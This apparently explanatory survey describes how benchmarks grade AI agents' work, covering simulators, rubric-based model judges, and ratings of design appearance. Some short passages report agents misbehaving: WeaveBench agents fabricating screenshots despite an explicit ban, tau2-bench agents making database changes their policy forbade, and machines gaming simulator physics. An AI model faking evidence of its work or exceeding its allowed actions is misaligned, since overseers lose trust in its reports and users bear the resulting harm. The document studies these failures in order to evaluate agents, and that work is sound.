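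BrickGPT's toy-brick structures are almost always sound because a program checks and corrects the model's work. As *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (2025) explains, a language model proposes one brick at a time, and the program rejects invalid bricks and asks for another. When the structure is complete, the program looks for bricks that would fall. If it finds any, it removes the first of them and everything placed after it, and the model continues from there. *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (2026) calls the resulting collision-free rate "algorithm enforced". It also reports that BrickGPT takes 895 seconds per structure because it repeatedly calls a physics simulator, while a model trained to build stable structures without these corrections takes 58 seconds.

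The score of 100 is correct because the bricks don't overlap, but it is poor evidence of design skill. The volunteers ranked BrickGPT last of the six systems on all three design measures. Under LMBuild's rules, even a single solid block scores 100 for both connection and collision, because it has no second part that could come loose or collide with it.

Simple designs also have an advantage on other measures. Qwen3.5-27B beat GPT-6 Astra on connection and, by 74.7 to 60.9, on assembly order. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its smaller assemblies, in which fewer things can go wrong. Cube3D has the opposite profile to BrickGPT. Its objects look the best of all, but almost none of the expected parts can move.

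When an expected movement failed in the commercial models' mechanisms, the most common cause was that the model had never built the moving part. This accounted for 57% of the failures, and another 17% occurred because the part had no joint to move it. Claude Opus 5, for example, made a toaster with a recognisable bread slot but no lever, timer or ejection mechanism, and a toilet with a plausible seat hinge but no flush handle. An inspector who looked only for gaps and collisions would find little wrong with either.

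### Missing skill or missing instructions

An agent that leaves the lever off a toaster may be unable to design a lever, or may not have inferred that the scorer would check for one. Liu and colleagues let models revise their work over three rounds, giving them a list of faults and several pictures after each submission, but this raised overall scores by only about 2%. When they added the functional requirements to the brief, the parts score rose by 10.3 points and the operation score by 12.0, averaged across models.

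The second result suggests that agents could build many of the missing parts but hadn't thought to. That is still a weakness, at least for a toaster, because a designer should know to include a lever without being told. Liu and colleagues similarly think the longer brief tests whether an agent can carry out a specification, while the short one also tests whether it can work out what the specification should be.

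But some of the requirements go beyond what a client would expect. The desk's storage subsystem includes pigeonholes, which most modern desks lack. Since every named component must be present and the weakest requirement sets the score, an ordinary desk with two good drawers could get zero for storage. The sheet for an oven lists a rotisserie spit, a heating element and a combustion chamber, although an electric oven doesn't need a combustion chamber. An object that scores low on such an item differs from a list compiled from Wikipedia, but it may still work.

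The longer brief also includes some of the part names used in scoring. The operation measure counts a component as present if one of the agent's part labels matches the name on the sheet, allowing for some synonyms. The functional brief for the desk lists "drawers, compartments, and pigeonholes", exactly as the sheet does. An agent might build the same open box from either brief, but label it "shelf" after reading the short one and "pigeonhole" after reading the long one. A box labelled "thermostat" could also count as a thermostat, since the rule for presence doesn't cover what is inside. Some of the 12-point gain may therefore come from better labels.

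Two tests would help separate these explanations. The researchers could reword the requirements without changing their meaning and see how much of the gain remains. They could also run the reference objects through the operation test, since a real desk that scores 50 would show that the sheet's requirements are too strict. LMBuild already runs a similar check on its rules about human use, such as whether a person can reach a control, and switches off any rule on which the reference object scores below half.

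If a full specification raised Claude Opus 5's operation score by the average 12 points, the score would still be only about 34, which leaves much of the shortfall unexplained. The missing levers and flush handles are good evidence that agents neglect mechanisms. It is much less certain how often their objects would work in practice, because the score also depends on how complete the sheet is and how the labels are worded.

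### What a simulator can and can't test

Scoring against a fixed list of components especially penalizes designs that do the same job in an unusual way. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) describes a more flexible approach. Its benchmark, FunCADBench, covers 46 families of mechanisms and starts from requests that leave out many details. The tests have to reflect both what the user wants the mechanism to do and how the particular design does it. For example, if two agents design a lifting platform, one might use a screw that the user turns and the other a pair of crossed arms that the user pushes together. A test that applied only a turning force would unfairly fail the second design. However, someone has to choose test conditions for each design, and designs that pass different tests are harder to compare.

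Simulation catches faults that are invisible in a picture. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) and *BuildArena* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) both have language models build machines in a simulated world. The first paper reports that some machines look sensible but fail because of subtle mechanical problems, while others look strange but score well by exploiting the simulator's physics. Those high scores are false accepts if the trick works only in the simulator, but if it would also work in reality, the machine may just be a successful design that looks odd.

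LMBuild's simulator makes simplifications that could cause errors in either direction. It gives every part the density of water, so a steel hinge weighs no more than a plastic one of the same size. For collisions, it mostly replaces each shape with its convex hull, the shape it would have if tightly wrapped. This fills in hollows, so the simulator may misjudge a drawer that moves inside a one-piece cabinet. It also doesn't model bending, breaking, wear or the strength of fasteners. Building the objects and trying them out would be the most direct way to check the scores, but Liu and colleagues leave that to future work.

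Even function can be scored without simulation, by comparing a design with a recorded one. *CADEngBench* (2026), for example, finds that plausible predictions of how parts fit together can differ from the connection recorded in the original assembly. The comparison detects mistakes that a glance would miss, but, as with other references, it can count a valid alternative as wrong, since a bolt and a clip may hold the same two parts together equally well.

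### Correct in the scene but invisible on screen

An object in an animation can be in the right place and still not serve its purpose if the viewer can't see it. *VibePrevisBench* (Chen, Diao and colleagues, 2026) scores position and function separately. The agent writes a program that uses Blender, a 3D modelling and animation application, to create a moving scene and render it as a plain grey video. Film-makers use such rough videos to plan shots, and some AI video generators can turn them into realistic footage. The 242 tasks start from scripts, photographs, opening frames or existing videos.

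The scorer first reruns the agent's program from scratch. If the program doesn't run, doesn't render the full video or produces a scene that won't reopen in Blender, the task scores zero. Otherwise, rule-based checks compare the scene with facts hidden from the agent, such as who enters a room, when, and from what height the camera films it. A typical task has about 400 of these checks. They allow some tolerance, so a person who should stop walking about four seconds in can stop a little early or late.

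Some facts will be true by luck, because a chair placed at random is often to the left of something. The scorer therefore shuffles the agent's own objects 200 times and measures how many facts still hold:

corrected score = (score − shuffled score) / (1 − shuffled score)

The corrected score has the same form as kappa. If 70% of the layout facts hold in the agent's scene and 40% hold after shuffling, the corrected score is 0.5. The scorer then lowers it in proportion to the share of facts whose objects are missing. Adding extra furniture doesn't help, because it also raises the shuffled score.

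A vision-language model then watches the video and describes it before seeing the brief. Next, it receives the brief and a checklist limited to facts that passed the rules, and marks each fact as clear, partly clear or not clear. A person or place counts as fully recognisable only if the model identified it in its first description.

The rules and the model judge each catch errors that the other misses. In one task, the camera should have filmed a group of riders at eye level, but a weak agent filmed them from high above. The video looked fine and the model judge gave it 95.5, but the rules caught the error. In another task, the video passed the rules because a car was in the frame and turned at the right moment, but the car was so far away that it appeared as a dot.

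Cases like the distant car are common. Across all 11 agents, 36% of the events in the briefs passed the rules and were clear on screen. Another 31% passed the rules but were only partly clear or not clear at all. Scoring by the rules alone would have credited the agents with 67% of the events, nearly twice the share that was clear on screen.

GPT-6 Astra came first, with 70.0 for the scene, 85.4 for the screen and an average of 77.7. The screen score covers only what the agent had already got right, so an agent that got half of the facts right and made all of those visible would score 100 on it. For GPT-6 Astra, 54% of events were both correct and clear, which suggests weaker staging than the 77.7 average does.

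To test the rules, Chen and colleagues deliberately damaged 12 good scenes, much as Mallis and colleagues did with CAD models. Delaying all the action by four seconds lowered the score by 9.8 points, and removing everyone but one person lowered it by 12.1. Lifting the people a metre off the ground lowered it by only 0.8. The model judge is unlikely to make up for this small penalty, because it is told that the rules already cover physical validity. A video full of floating people could therefore score highly on both checks, even though any viewer would notice the problem.

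People also compared 242 pairs of videos and chose the one in each pair that was easier to understand. The agents' win rates had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with their average screen scores. This supports using the screen check to rank agents, but it doesn't test the scene check, because a video can be easy to understand and still show the wrong thing.

When an agent has to recreate an existing video, the brief leaves little out because the video shows what the scene should contain. Yet DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's scene score rose by 14.0 points on five such tasks when the model received a written description instead of the video. This suggests that the agent could build much more than it could work out from watching, though five tasks are very few. The description came from the hidden facts, so the gain is an upper limit on what better viewing could achieve.

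Looking at their own work helped agents little, as in LMBuild. In the third of runs where agents viewed the most images, they viewed 3.3 times as many as in the third where they viewed the fewest, but scored only 0.8 points higher after adjusting for task difficulty. In about half of the runs where agents commented on their renders, they said the result matched the brief or looked right. Those runs had wrong camera angles about as often as the others.

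## Grading meaning and completeness with rubrics

Programs can check some results, such as whether a drawer opens in a simulator, but they can't reliably check whether a memo makes a sound case for a takeover. For work like the memo, benchmark designers write a rubric, and a model judge usually grades the work against each criterion.

*BankerToolBench* (2026), the banking benchmark from which Dücker and colleagues drew their criteria, includes a task to value the drug company Capricor Therapeutics. The agent gets a folder of documents and access to market data, and has to build spreadsheet tabs that end in a discounted cash flow valuation, which estimates a company's worth from the cash it is expected to generate. A rubric might divide the grading into separate checks, such as whether the discount rate matches the brief, whether the valuation tab takes its cash flows from the forecast tab,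 and whether any year is missing. If senior bankers instead gave the whole result a mark out of ten, they might weigh the same faults differently, and the mark wouldn't show what to fix. Bankers write the benchmark's rubrics and weight each criterion by importance.

In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives the task, the output and one criterion. It looks for relevant evidence, compares it with the criterion, and returns "met" or "unmet" with a short reason. The comparison can go wrong even when the evidence is easy to find. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condensed example. A coding agent had hidden instructions never to reveal passwords or keys, and not to mention this rule. When the user asked for a key, the agent refused, but explained that a rule forbade it. The criterion was that the agent should not quote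 or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge marked it as met because the agent had revealed no secrets, even though the agent had paraphrased its instructions by explaining the rule.

### Four ways for a judge to see the work

A judge also needs access to the evidence. Dücker and colleagues compared four graders that differ in what they can inspect. Take the criterion that the valuation tab draws its cash flows from the forecast tab:

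- **AutoRubric** reads only the agent's transcript. It can look for the command that wrote the formula, but it never opens the finished spreadsheet.
- **Archipelago** finds the files that the agent changed, extracts their text and gives that to a model. The text may show the right number without showing whether the cell contains a formula or a typed figure.
- **Agent-as-a-Judge** follows a fixed procedure of locating files, reading them and reaching a verdict. It may have no step for tracing a formula.
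- **Gandalf**, which Dücker and colleagues built, is itself an agent with a terminal. It can open the spreadsheet, read the formula and follow it to the other tab. It works on a copy, so it can't alter what it grades.

The test, called BankerVerifierBench, consists of the 2,464 criteria that two bankers each marked independently, with a kappa of 0.82. There is one attempt for each of the 24 tasks, by either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GLM-5. Since 66.3% of the criteria were met, plain accuracy flatters a lenient grader. Dücker and colleagues therefore rank graders by their F1 on unmet criteria, which combines two shares:

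precision = unmet criteria correctly flagged / all criteria flagged as unmet

recall = unmet criteria correctly flagged / all unmet criteria

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an average run, Gandalf correctly flagged 716 of the 831 unmet criteria and wrongly flagged 111 criteria that the agents had met. Its precision was 716/827, or 0.87, and its recall was 716/831, or 0.86, which gives an F1 of 0.86. A grader that always answers "met" has a recall and F1 of 0.

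These are the results when all four graders used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash:

| Grader | Wrong verdicts | F1 on unmet criteria | Cost of grading all 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | 0.864 | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | 0.852 | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | no more than 0.852 | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | 0.702 | $53.25 |

Agent-as-a-Judge shows why accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge applies a rubric. Its judge was right 81.5% of the time but found only 535 of the 831 unmet criteria, missing more than a third of them.

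Gandalf's lead over Archipelago in this table is too small to be significant. Its clearer advantage is its lower cost. Gandalf grades about half a rubric in one session and can reuse what it has already read, while AutoRubric sends the whole transcript again for every criterion. With the more expensive GPT-5.4, AutoRubric cost $189 on a single task, and the researchers stopped the run. Gandalf's lead in quality over Archipelago also grew with GPT-5.4. Gandalf scored 0.892 for $49.46, and Archipelago scored 0.765 for $144.64.

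The best grader design depends on where the evidence is. Dücker and colleagues also tested the graders on 396 criteria from personal errands, such as arranging meetings and sending messages. Archipelago's error rate doubled to 21.8%, probably because extracted text gives little evidence of whether a message was sent. AutoRubric did well because sending a message leaves a clear entry in the transcript. It reached an F1 of 0.934 for $1.43, compared with Gandalf's 0.955 for $7.68. These F1 scores can't be compared with the banking ones, because most of the errand criteria were unmet. A grader that always answered "unmet" would score 0.747 on the errands and 0.504 on the banking tasks. Agent-as-a-Judge with GPT-5.4 Mini only matched that baseline on the errands.

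Gandalf's makers also built both tests, and they derived Gandalf's design principles from an earlier version of the banking rubrics. They gave Gandalf a page of banking conventions that the other three graders didn't receive, but this seems to have mattered little, because its F1 barely changed without them. RewardKit, a separately developed grader that also opens the files as an agent, provides better evidence that the general approach works without Gandalf's particular software, at least on these tasks. With GPT-5.4 Mini, it scored 0.884 for $10.68, against Gandalf's 0.883 for $14.00. Others can check only the banking test, because the errand test isn't public.

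F1 also doesn't show which kind of mistake a grader makes. Switching Gandalf from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-6.1 Sol barely changed its F1, from 0.864 to 0.849, but false accepts fell from about 115 to 22 per run and false rejects rose from about 111 to 266. The stricter GPT-6.1 Sol judge would suit a bank that wants to catch every error before a client does, but not a developer whose agent keeps losing credit for correct work.

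### Wording, batching and voting

RuVerBench, the test that Peng and colleagues released in June 2026, covers two other kinds of work, with 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for transcripts of coding agents. The transcripts average 49,400 tokens (the word fragments that models read), about seven times the length of the reports. Two groups of annotators labelled every criterion and agreed with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers rechecked every disagreement.

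Balanced accuracy, the metric used to score judges, is the average of the share of met criteria that a judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on research, with 94.7, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding, with 89.4. Measured against the final labels, the two groups of annotators averaged 94.5 on research and 90.5 on coding. The best judges were therefore about as accurate as trained annotators, even though the annotators had an advantage because their own verdicts helped determine the final labels.

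These scores are for unusually clear criteria. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on personal preference, combined several conditions or lacked necessary information, such as one that asked for the "most up-to-date" data without giving a date. A judge will presumably do worse on a rubric that still contains such criteria.

Judges made two typical mistakes. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title and two other details, but the judge passed a row that contained different information about the same study. At other times, judges added their own requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a correct description of a filter for copied code because the answer didn't call the filter a "necessary" safeguard. Three leading models mostly made different mistakes, with an average overlap of only 16% on research and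 21% on coding, so adding a judge from another company could catch many of them.

Peng and colleagues then tried three common ways of adjusting a judge, using six models and a fifth of the criteria:

A strict prompt telling the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score as a judge on coding by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Anyone who changes the judge model should therefore test the prompt again.

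Batching several criteria into one call saves money. On research reports, its effect on accuracy was mixed and mostly small. On coding transcripts, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points at five. Gandalf, by contrast, did slightly better with 16 criteria per session (0.880) than with 4 (0.870). One likely reason is that Gandalf can go back to a file for each criterion, while the judges in RuVerBench had to answer everything from one reading of a long transcript.

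**Majority voting.** The same judge grades a criterion several times and the most common verdict wins. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. If a judge is right with probability p on each try, the majority of three votes is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Majority voting helps when a grader is usually right on a criterion and hurts when it is usually wrong. If each vote is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, but if each is right only 30% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 21.6%. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria. On those, it was right 10.5% of the time with one vote and never with nine, and its overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

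The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. A fifth of the coding criteria is about 169, of which perhaps 29 are unmet, and the overall score is the average of four category scores. If one category has only three unmet criteria, a single changed verdict can move the overall score by 4 points. The large losses from batching are probably real, but a difference of 2 or 3 points on coding could easily be noise.

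### A consistent judge that was usually too lenient

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same work, but that verdict can still be wrong. For example, a judge that passes everything is perfectly consistent, even though it passes bad work. Repeating the test won't reveal an error that the judge makes every time, and voting won't fix it.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured the difference on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. In this benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated airline or retail customer and can change database records, subject to a written policy. Two agents, running GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, each worked through 90 tasks three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,160 conversations. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final database and the agent's actions with a stored answer.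 A company with real customers has no stored answers, so it often uses a model to judge the conversation instead.

The judge, GPT-4.1 Mini, graded every conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

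By these counts, the judge passed 2,065 of the 2,160 conversations, or 96%. This explains most of its consistency, since a judge that passes nearly everything will nearly always give the same verdict again. Two graders with these pass rates would agree 53.1% of the time by chance, so the observed agreement of 56.2% gives a kappa of only about 0.07.

The benchmark's scoring can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any grader's verdict. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. In the main experiment the judge passed all 11, whether or not it had the policy. That judge saw shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with full ones and with stronger models:

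| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
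| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

The simple rule uses no model. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one, and it fails the conversation if the two don't match.

The rule caught all 11 forbidden cases, but the definition of a forbidden case guaranteed that it would. Im counted a case as forbidden only if people judged the decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, and the rule tests for exactly that second condition. The rule's 76.6% agreement with people on task success is better evidence, because the definitions don't guarantee it. None of the judges did significantly better.

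The rule also uses information that the judges don't have, since someone has to record for each task whether a change is right. Im suggests that a company could do this for each type of request. That might work for address changes, but not for cancellations, where the right answer depends on the ticket. The rule also doesn't check what the agent changed. People judged the decision about changing the database to be wrong in 53 conversations, and the rule missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the agent was right to make a change but got its content or timing wrong.

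GPT-5.6 Sol's results with the policy show why a grader shouldn't be judged only by the faults it finds. The model caught every forbidden change, but it also failed 40 of 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. The policy seems to have made the model stricter without helping it tell good work from bad.

People also found the policy difficult. When Im and the colleague judged whether the agent had complied with it, their kappa was only 0.31, even after they met to agree on the criterion. No automatic grader did better than always answering "compliant". A judge's low score on this question may therefore be due as much to the question as to the judge.

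The study doesn't show that today's best judges would pass such changes. Its main judge was a small model from April 2025, all the judges came from OpenAI, and 11 cases is a small sample. But the method still applies. A team that reports only how often its judge repeats its verdicts has not shown that those verdicts are right. Testing the judge on a few dozen labelled examples of serious faults would be much more informative.

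Missing evidence also caused errors in another part of the same study. In three of the four conditions, a second model checked each proposed change before it happened, and in the strictest one it could block the change. Without these checks, forbidden changes occurred in 11.1% of conversations, and the checks didn't significantly reduce that rate. The checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail conversation, the order's status began at character 950, so the model rejected a legitimate change five times because it couldn't confirm the status.

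### No credit without evidence

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instructs its judge to give no credit for a criterion that it can't verify itself. The benchmark has 114 computer tasks that require both a graphical desktop and typed commands, such as reading a chart on a monitoring screen and then editing the settings of the server being monitored.

The judge, an agent running GPT-5.5, divides each required file into three to eight clauses. For a screenshot, these might be that it shows the real application, that the list on screen has at least 100 items, and that the tag marking the fault is red. The judge opens the files, looks at the images and reads the record of the agent's actions. Then it marks each clause as satisfied, partly satisfied or false, and cites what it saw. Partly satisfied clauses count half:

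correctness = (satisfied + ½ × partly satisfied) / all clauses

If a clause that the brief calls essential is not satisfied, the file's correctness can't exceed 0.4, however good the rest is.

The rule protects against work that only looks finished. In many attempts, agents drew fake screenshots with a graphics library instead of capturing the screen. Their instructions explicitly banned this and allowed them to leave a note explaining why a screenshot was missing, which would have lost them only that file's points. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the tasks when a judge saw only the final files, but 33.3% when the judge could also inspect the agent's steps. The drop reflects more than the fake files, because one proven fabrication reduces the score for the whole attempt to zero, including any genuine files.

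Assuming the worst when a judge can't verify something turns possible false accepts into possible false rejects. If the judge lacks the software to open a drawing, even a perfect drawing gets no credit. Li and colleagues soften this for missing files. Their judge must check the record before failing them, and can give half credit if it finds that the agent did the work. Other criteria are hard to verify because no single passage proves them. To confirm that an agent never contacted the client, for example, a judge has to read the entire record. A benchmark could report such cases separately as "could not verify", which would show how much of a low score comes from the agent and how much from the judge.

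### Qualities that a rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge can only answer the questions in the rubric. A rubric for the Capricor valuation might list every tab and figure the bankers want but have no criterion that penalizes 30 needless tabs that bury the answer. The bankers who write it can't foresee every way an agent might spoil a document. They could add a general criterion, such as "a senior banker could send this to a client unchanged", but that brings back the broad judgement the rubric was meant to replace.

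Work can also meet every criterion and fail as a whole. Suppose the rubric asks for a patient count, a growth rate and a price, each with a source. The agent could find a reasonable figure for each and still forecast that, by the tenth year, the drug will treat more patients than have the disease. A criterion that compares the forecast with the number of people who have the disease would catch this, but the rubric's author would have to think of it. Criteria that connect different parts of the work are also among the hardest to grade. In the banking study, each of the four graders was wrong on at least 14% of the criteria that required tracing a value from one place to another.

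A high average score can also hide a fatal flaw. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that the banking benchmark's original rubrics averaged 150 criteria, including some on whether the work was ready for clients, and that the bankers would not have sent any of the outputs to a client. An output could therefore earn a respectable share of the points and still need a banker to fix it before it went to a client.

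Some evidence suggests that rubric scores track overall quality. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, graded code patches with rubrics and found that patches which passed the reference tests mostly scored near the top, while the scores of failing patches were lower or more spread out. But METR's study of merged patches showed that passing tests is only part of what a maintainer wants. The banking tasks lack a comparison between rubric scores and overall quality, but it would be easy to collect. After marking a rubric, each banker could also say whether they would send the document as it stands. Their answers would show whether a document that scores 90% usually needs five minutes of corrections or an evening of rebuilding the financial model.

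## Grading appearance

Two posters can meet every criterion in a rubric even though one looks much better than the other. Scorers judge appearance in three ways. A program can measure properties of the layout, such as whether the text stands out from its background. A vision-language model can grade a screenshot or a rendered image. Or people can choose between pairs of designs, and a statistical model can turn their votes into ratings.

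### Properties that a program can measure

Contrast is one of the easier properties to compute. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, define it as

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ and L₂ are the luminances of the lighter and darker colours, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Grey text with a luminance of 0.3 on a white page has a contrast of 1.05/0.35 = 3, below the 4.5 that the guidelines normally require for body text. A program can also measure alignment by comparing the edges of elements, overlap by computing the area that two elements share, and legibility by running text recognition and comparing the result with the intended words.

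Such measures find definite faults, but they are weak guides to whether people think a design works. Nag, K J and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Design Review System*, compared them with model judges. The figures are correlations with human ratings of three properties:

| Grader | Alignment | Overlap | Whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed measures | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
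| GPT-4o as a team of specialised reviewers | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The program does worse even on overlap, which it can calculate exactly, probably because people rate whether an overlap is a mistake. A title can cover as much of a photograph when it is over empty sky as when it is over somebody's face, but covering the face is more likely to be a mistake.

*Graphic-Design-Bench* (Deganutti, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) relies almost entirely on automatic measures. Its 50 tasks use real templates that store each text box, picture and shape as a separate layer, so a program can compute how far a model places an element from its original position, how large an error in font size or animation timing is, and how different two colours look to the eye. Text recognition checks whether the required words came out right. When two image models designed layouts from descriptions, text-recognition accuracy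 was 73% and 75%.

To grade overall appearance, the benchmark uses models trained to predict which images people prefer. These models can misjudge a design. In one task, two image models had to reshape 13 tall designs for a shorter format. People who checked the results found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image kept all the essential elements in every design, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 did so in only 3. Yet all three preference models scored GPT-Image-1.5 higher. They receive a text prompt and the new image, but not the original design, so a tidy layout with a missing picture can still score well. Deganutti and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark lacks evaluation by professional designers.

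### From votes to a ranking

Human preference votes avoid the need to define good design. Suppose people compare three posters, with 30 votes for each pair:

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 20–10 |
| B against C | 20–10 |
| A against C | 24–6 |

The Bradley-Terry model gives each poster a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these votes exactly, since A should beat B in 4/6 of votes, B should beat C in 2/3, and A should beat C in 4/5. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to a logarithmic scale. If doubling the strength adds 120 points, the posters might be rated 1,120, 1,000 and 880.

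This works better than counting wins when designs face different opponents. If a fourth poster, D, meets only C and wins 20–10, it has won 67% of its votes, while B has won 50%. The model still gives both a strength of 2, because B also had to face A.

The same rating can result from different voter preferences. A result of 20–10 could mean that all the voters found the choice difficult and leaned slightly towards A, or that a third of them firmly prefer B's style.

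The way people vote also affects the scores. *UI-Bench* (2025), which compares tools that build websites and apps, has expert designers judge the designs without knowing which tool made each one. It avoids open public voting partly because voters influence each other. It cites an experiment in which one early upvote raised a post's final score by about 25%.

### How much designers agree

Even experts working independently agree only moderately. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers compared posters, logos, flyers and other work from four image generators. They were split into two groups of five, and each group judged 80 briefs per criterion. On average, two designers chose the same image in about 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lowest on colour harmony, at 55%, and highest on whether the requested text appeared correctly,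 at 61%.

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) found slightly more agreement on phone screens. Twenty designers each judged the same 600 pairs, and two designers agreed 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.25. They agreed most on forms (72%), where a clear layout matters more than atmosphere, and much less on login pages and media players. When the designers explained their choices on the most contested pairs, many of the differences were matters of style. Some thought dark themes looked premium, while others found light ones more trustworthy. They also disagreed about whether a screen should have large decorative pictures or go straight to the task.

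A judge that matches an individual designer 60% of the time may therefore be doing about as well as a colleague would.

### Model judges shown the finished work

*Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpenDesign, a benchmark of 840 web page tasks. GPT-5 scores a screenshot of each page, with up to 40 points for following the instructions, 30 for aesthetics and readability, and 30 for structure. A second agent clicks on parts of the page and counts how many respond correctly, since a screenshot can't show whether a menu opens.

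OpenDesign's ranking of ten models almost matched that of Design Arena, a public site where people vote on designs. The rank correlation was 0.98. A second measure of agreement was 0.91, which means only 2 of the 45 pairs of models were in a different order. This is good evidence that the judge can rank models, at least when their scores are far apart, as they were for established models on the benchmark, which scored from 41 to 81. As with LMBuild's aesthetic scores, a good ranking of systems doesn't guarantee good choices between individual designs.

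Xiao and colleagues tested individual choices on 200 pairs of pages. Ten professors and graduate students agreed with each other 68.7% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed with them 80.9% of the time. A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it picks the page most of them prefer. For example, if each person independently picks the more popular page 80% of the time, two people agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always picks the popular page agrees with each of them 80% of the time. The result suggests that GPT-5 was very good at predicting the popular choice in this sample.

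Another benchmark, *AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), has 138 tasks in six areas, including games and web pages. In one series of tasks, an agent builds the board game Gomoku (five in a row) and keeps adding features. A script opens the game, clicks on the board and records the screen. Claude Sonnet 4 then grades the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the screenshots and recordings, and the final score is the average of the two. Good code can therefore make up for an ugly game, since 9 out of 10 for code and 3 out of 10 for appearance average to 6, which is a pass.

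Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.93 between their model judges and four human experts on 50 tasks. This is strong evidence that the judges apply the rubrics much as people do, but little evidence about their taste, because the experts also graded from the rubrics and weren't asked which of two games looked better. Games and web pages are two of the benchmark's six areas, alongside back-end programming, code generation, research and tool use. If they also made up a third of the sample, the visual evidence would come from about 17 tasks, too few to detect, say, a preference for dark themes. Professional designers reached a kappa of only 0.25 in *DesignPref*. Kappas from different tasks are only roughly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that the rubrics left little room for taste. A better test would have designers choose between pairs of finished games without a rubric, and would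 report agreement on visual work separately.

In mechanical design, judges often grade whether an object looks like what the brief described, which is closer to semantic grading than to grading beauty. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision judge for 100 practical designs, such as a cable organiser with a phone stand. The judge, GLM-4.6V, receives eight views of each object and gives marks out of 10 for five groups of features and for overall similarity to the intended design. GPT-5.2's objects averaged 8.17 for overall similarity but no more than 5.05 for any group of features, so the judge seems to mark overall similarity much more generously than specific features.

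These averages also leave out every design whose program failed to run. MiniMax M2.1 had the best mark for details, 4.45, but only 19% of its programs ran. Gemini 3 Flash got 3.46, and 83% of its programs ran. Counting failures as zero would reverse their order, with MiniMax at 0.85 and Gemini at 2.87.

Three students with engineering backgrounds re-scored some of the designs without knowing which model had made them. Wang and colleagues report that the students mostly ranked the models in the same order as the judge, but give no agreement figure. This is some reason to trust the judge on large differences between models, but it is still uncertain how accurate the individual scores are.

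### When computed scores are tied

A model judge might be most useful where good models get similar scores on computed measures. De Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà (2026) tested this in *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* with a system called LLMForge. Seven models specified 97 mechanical parts, such as plates with bolt holes, and could revise each part in response to feedback. In the first experiment, a program scored the file, the solid, the required features and the rendered image. In the second, a vision judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also rated how well three views of the part matched the brief, and its rating made up a fifth of the total score.

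| Model | Total, computed measures | Total with judge | Judge's rating | Valid parts with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.890 | 0.850 | 0.625 | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.522 | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.885 | 0.846 | 0.517 | 99% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.885 | 0.842 | 0.511 | 100% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.678 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.575 | 0.552 | 0.575 | 48% |
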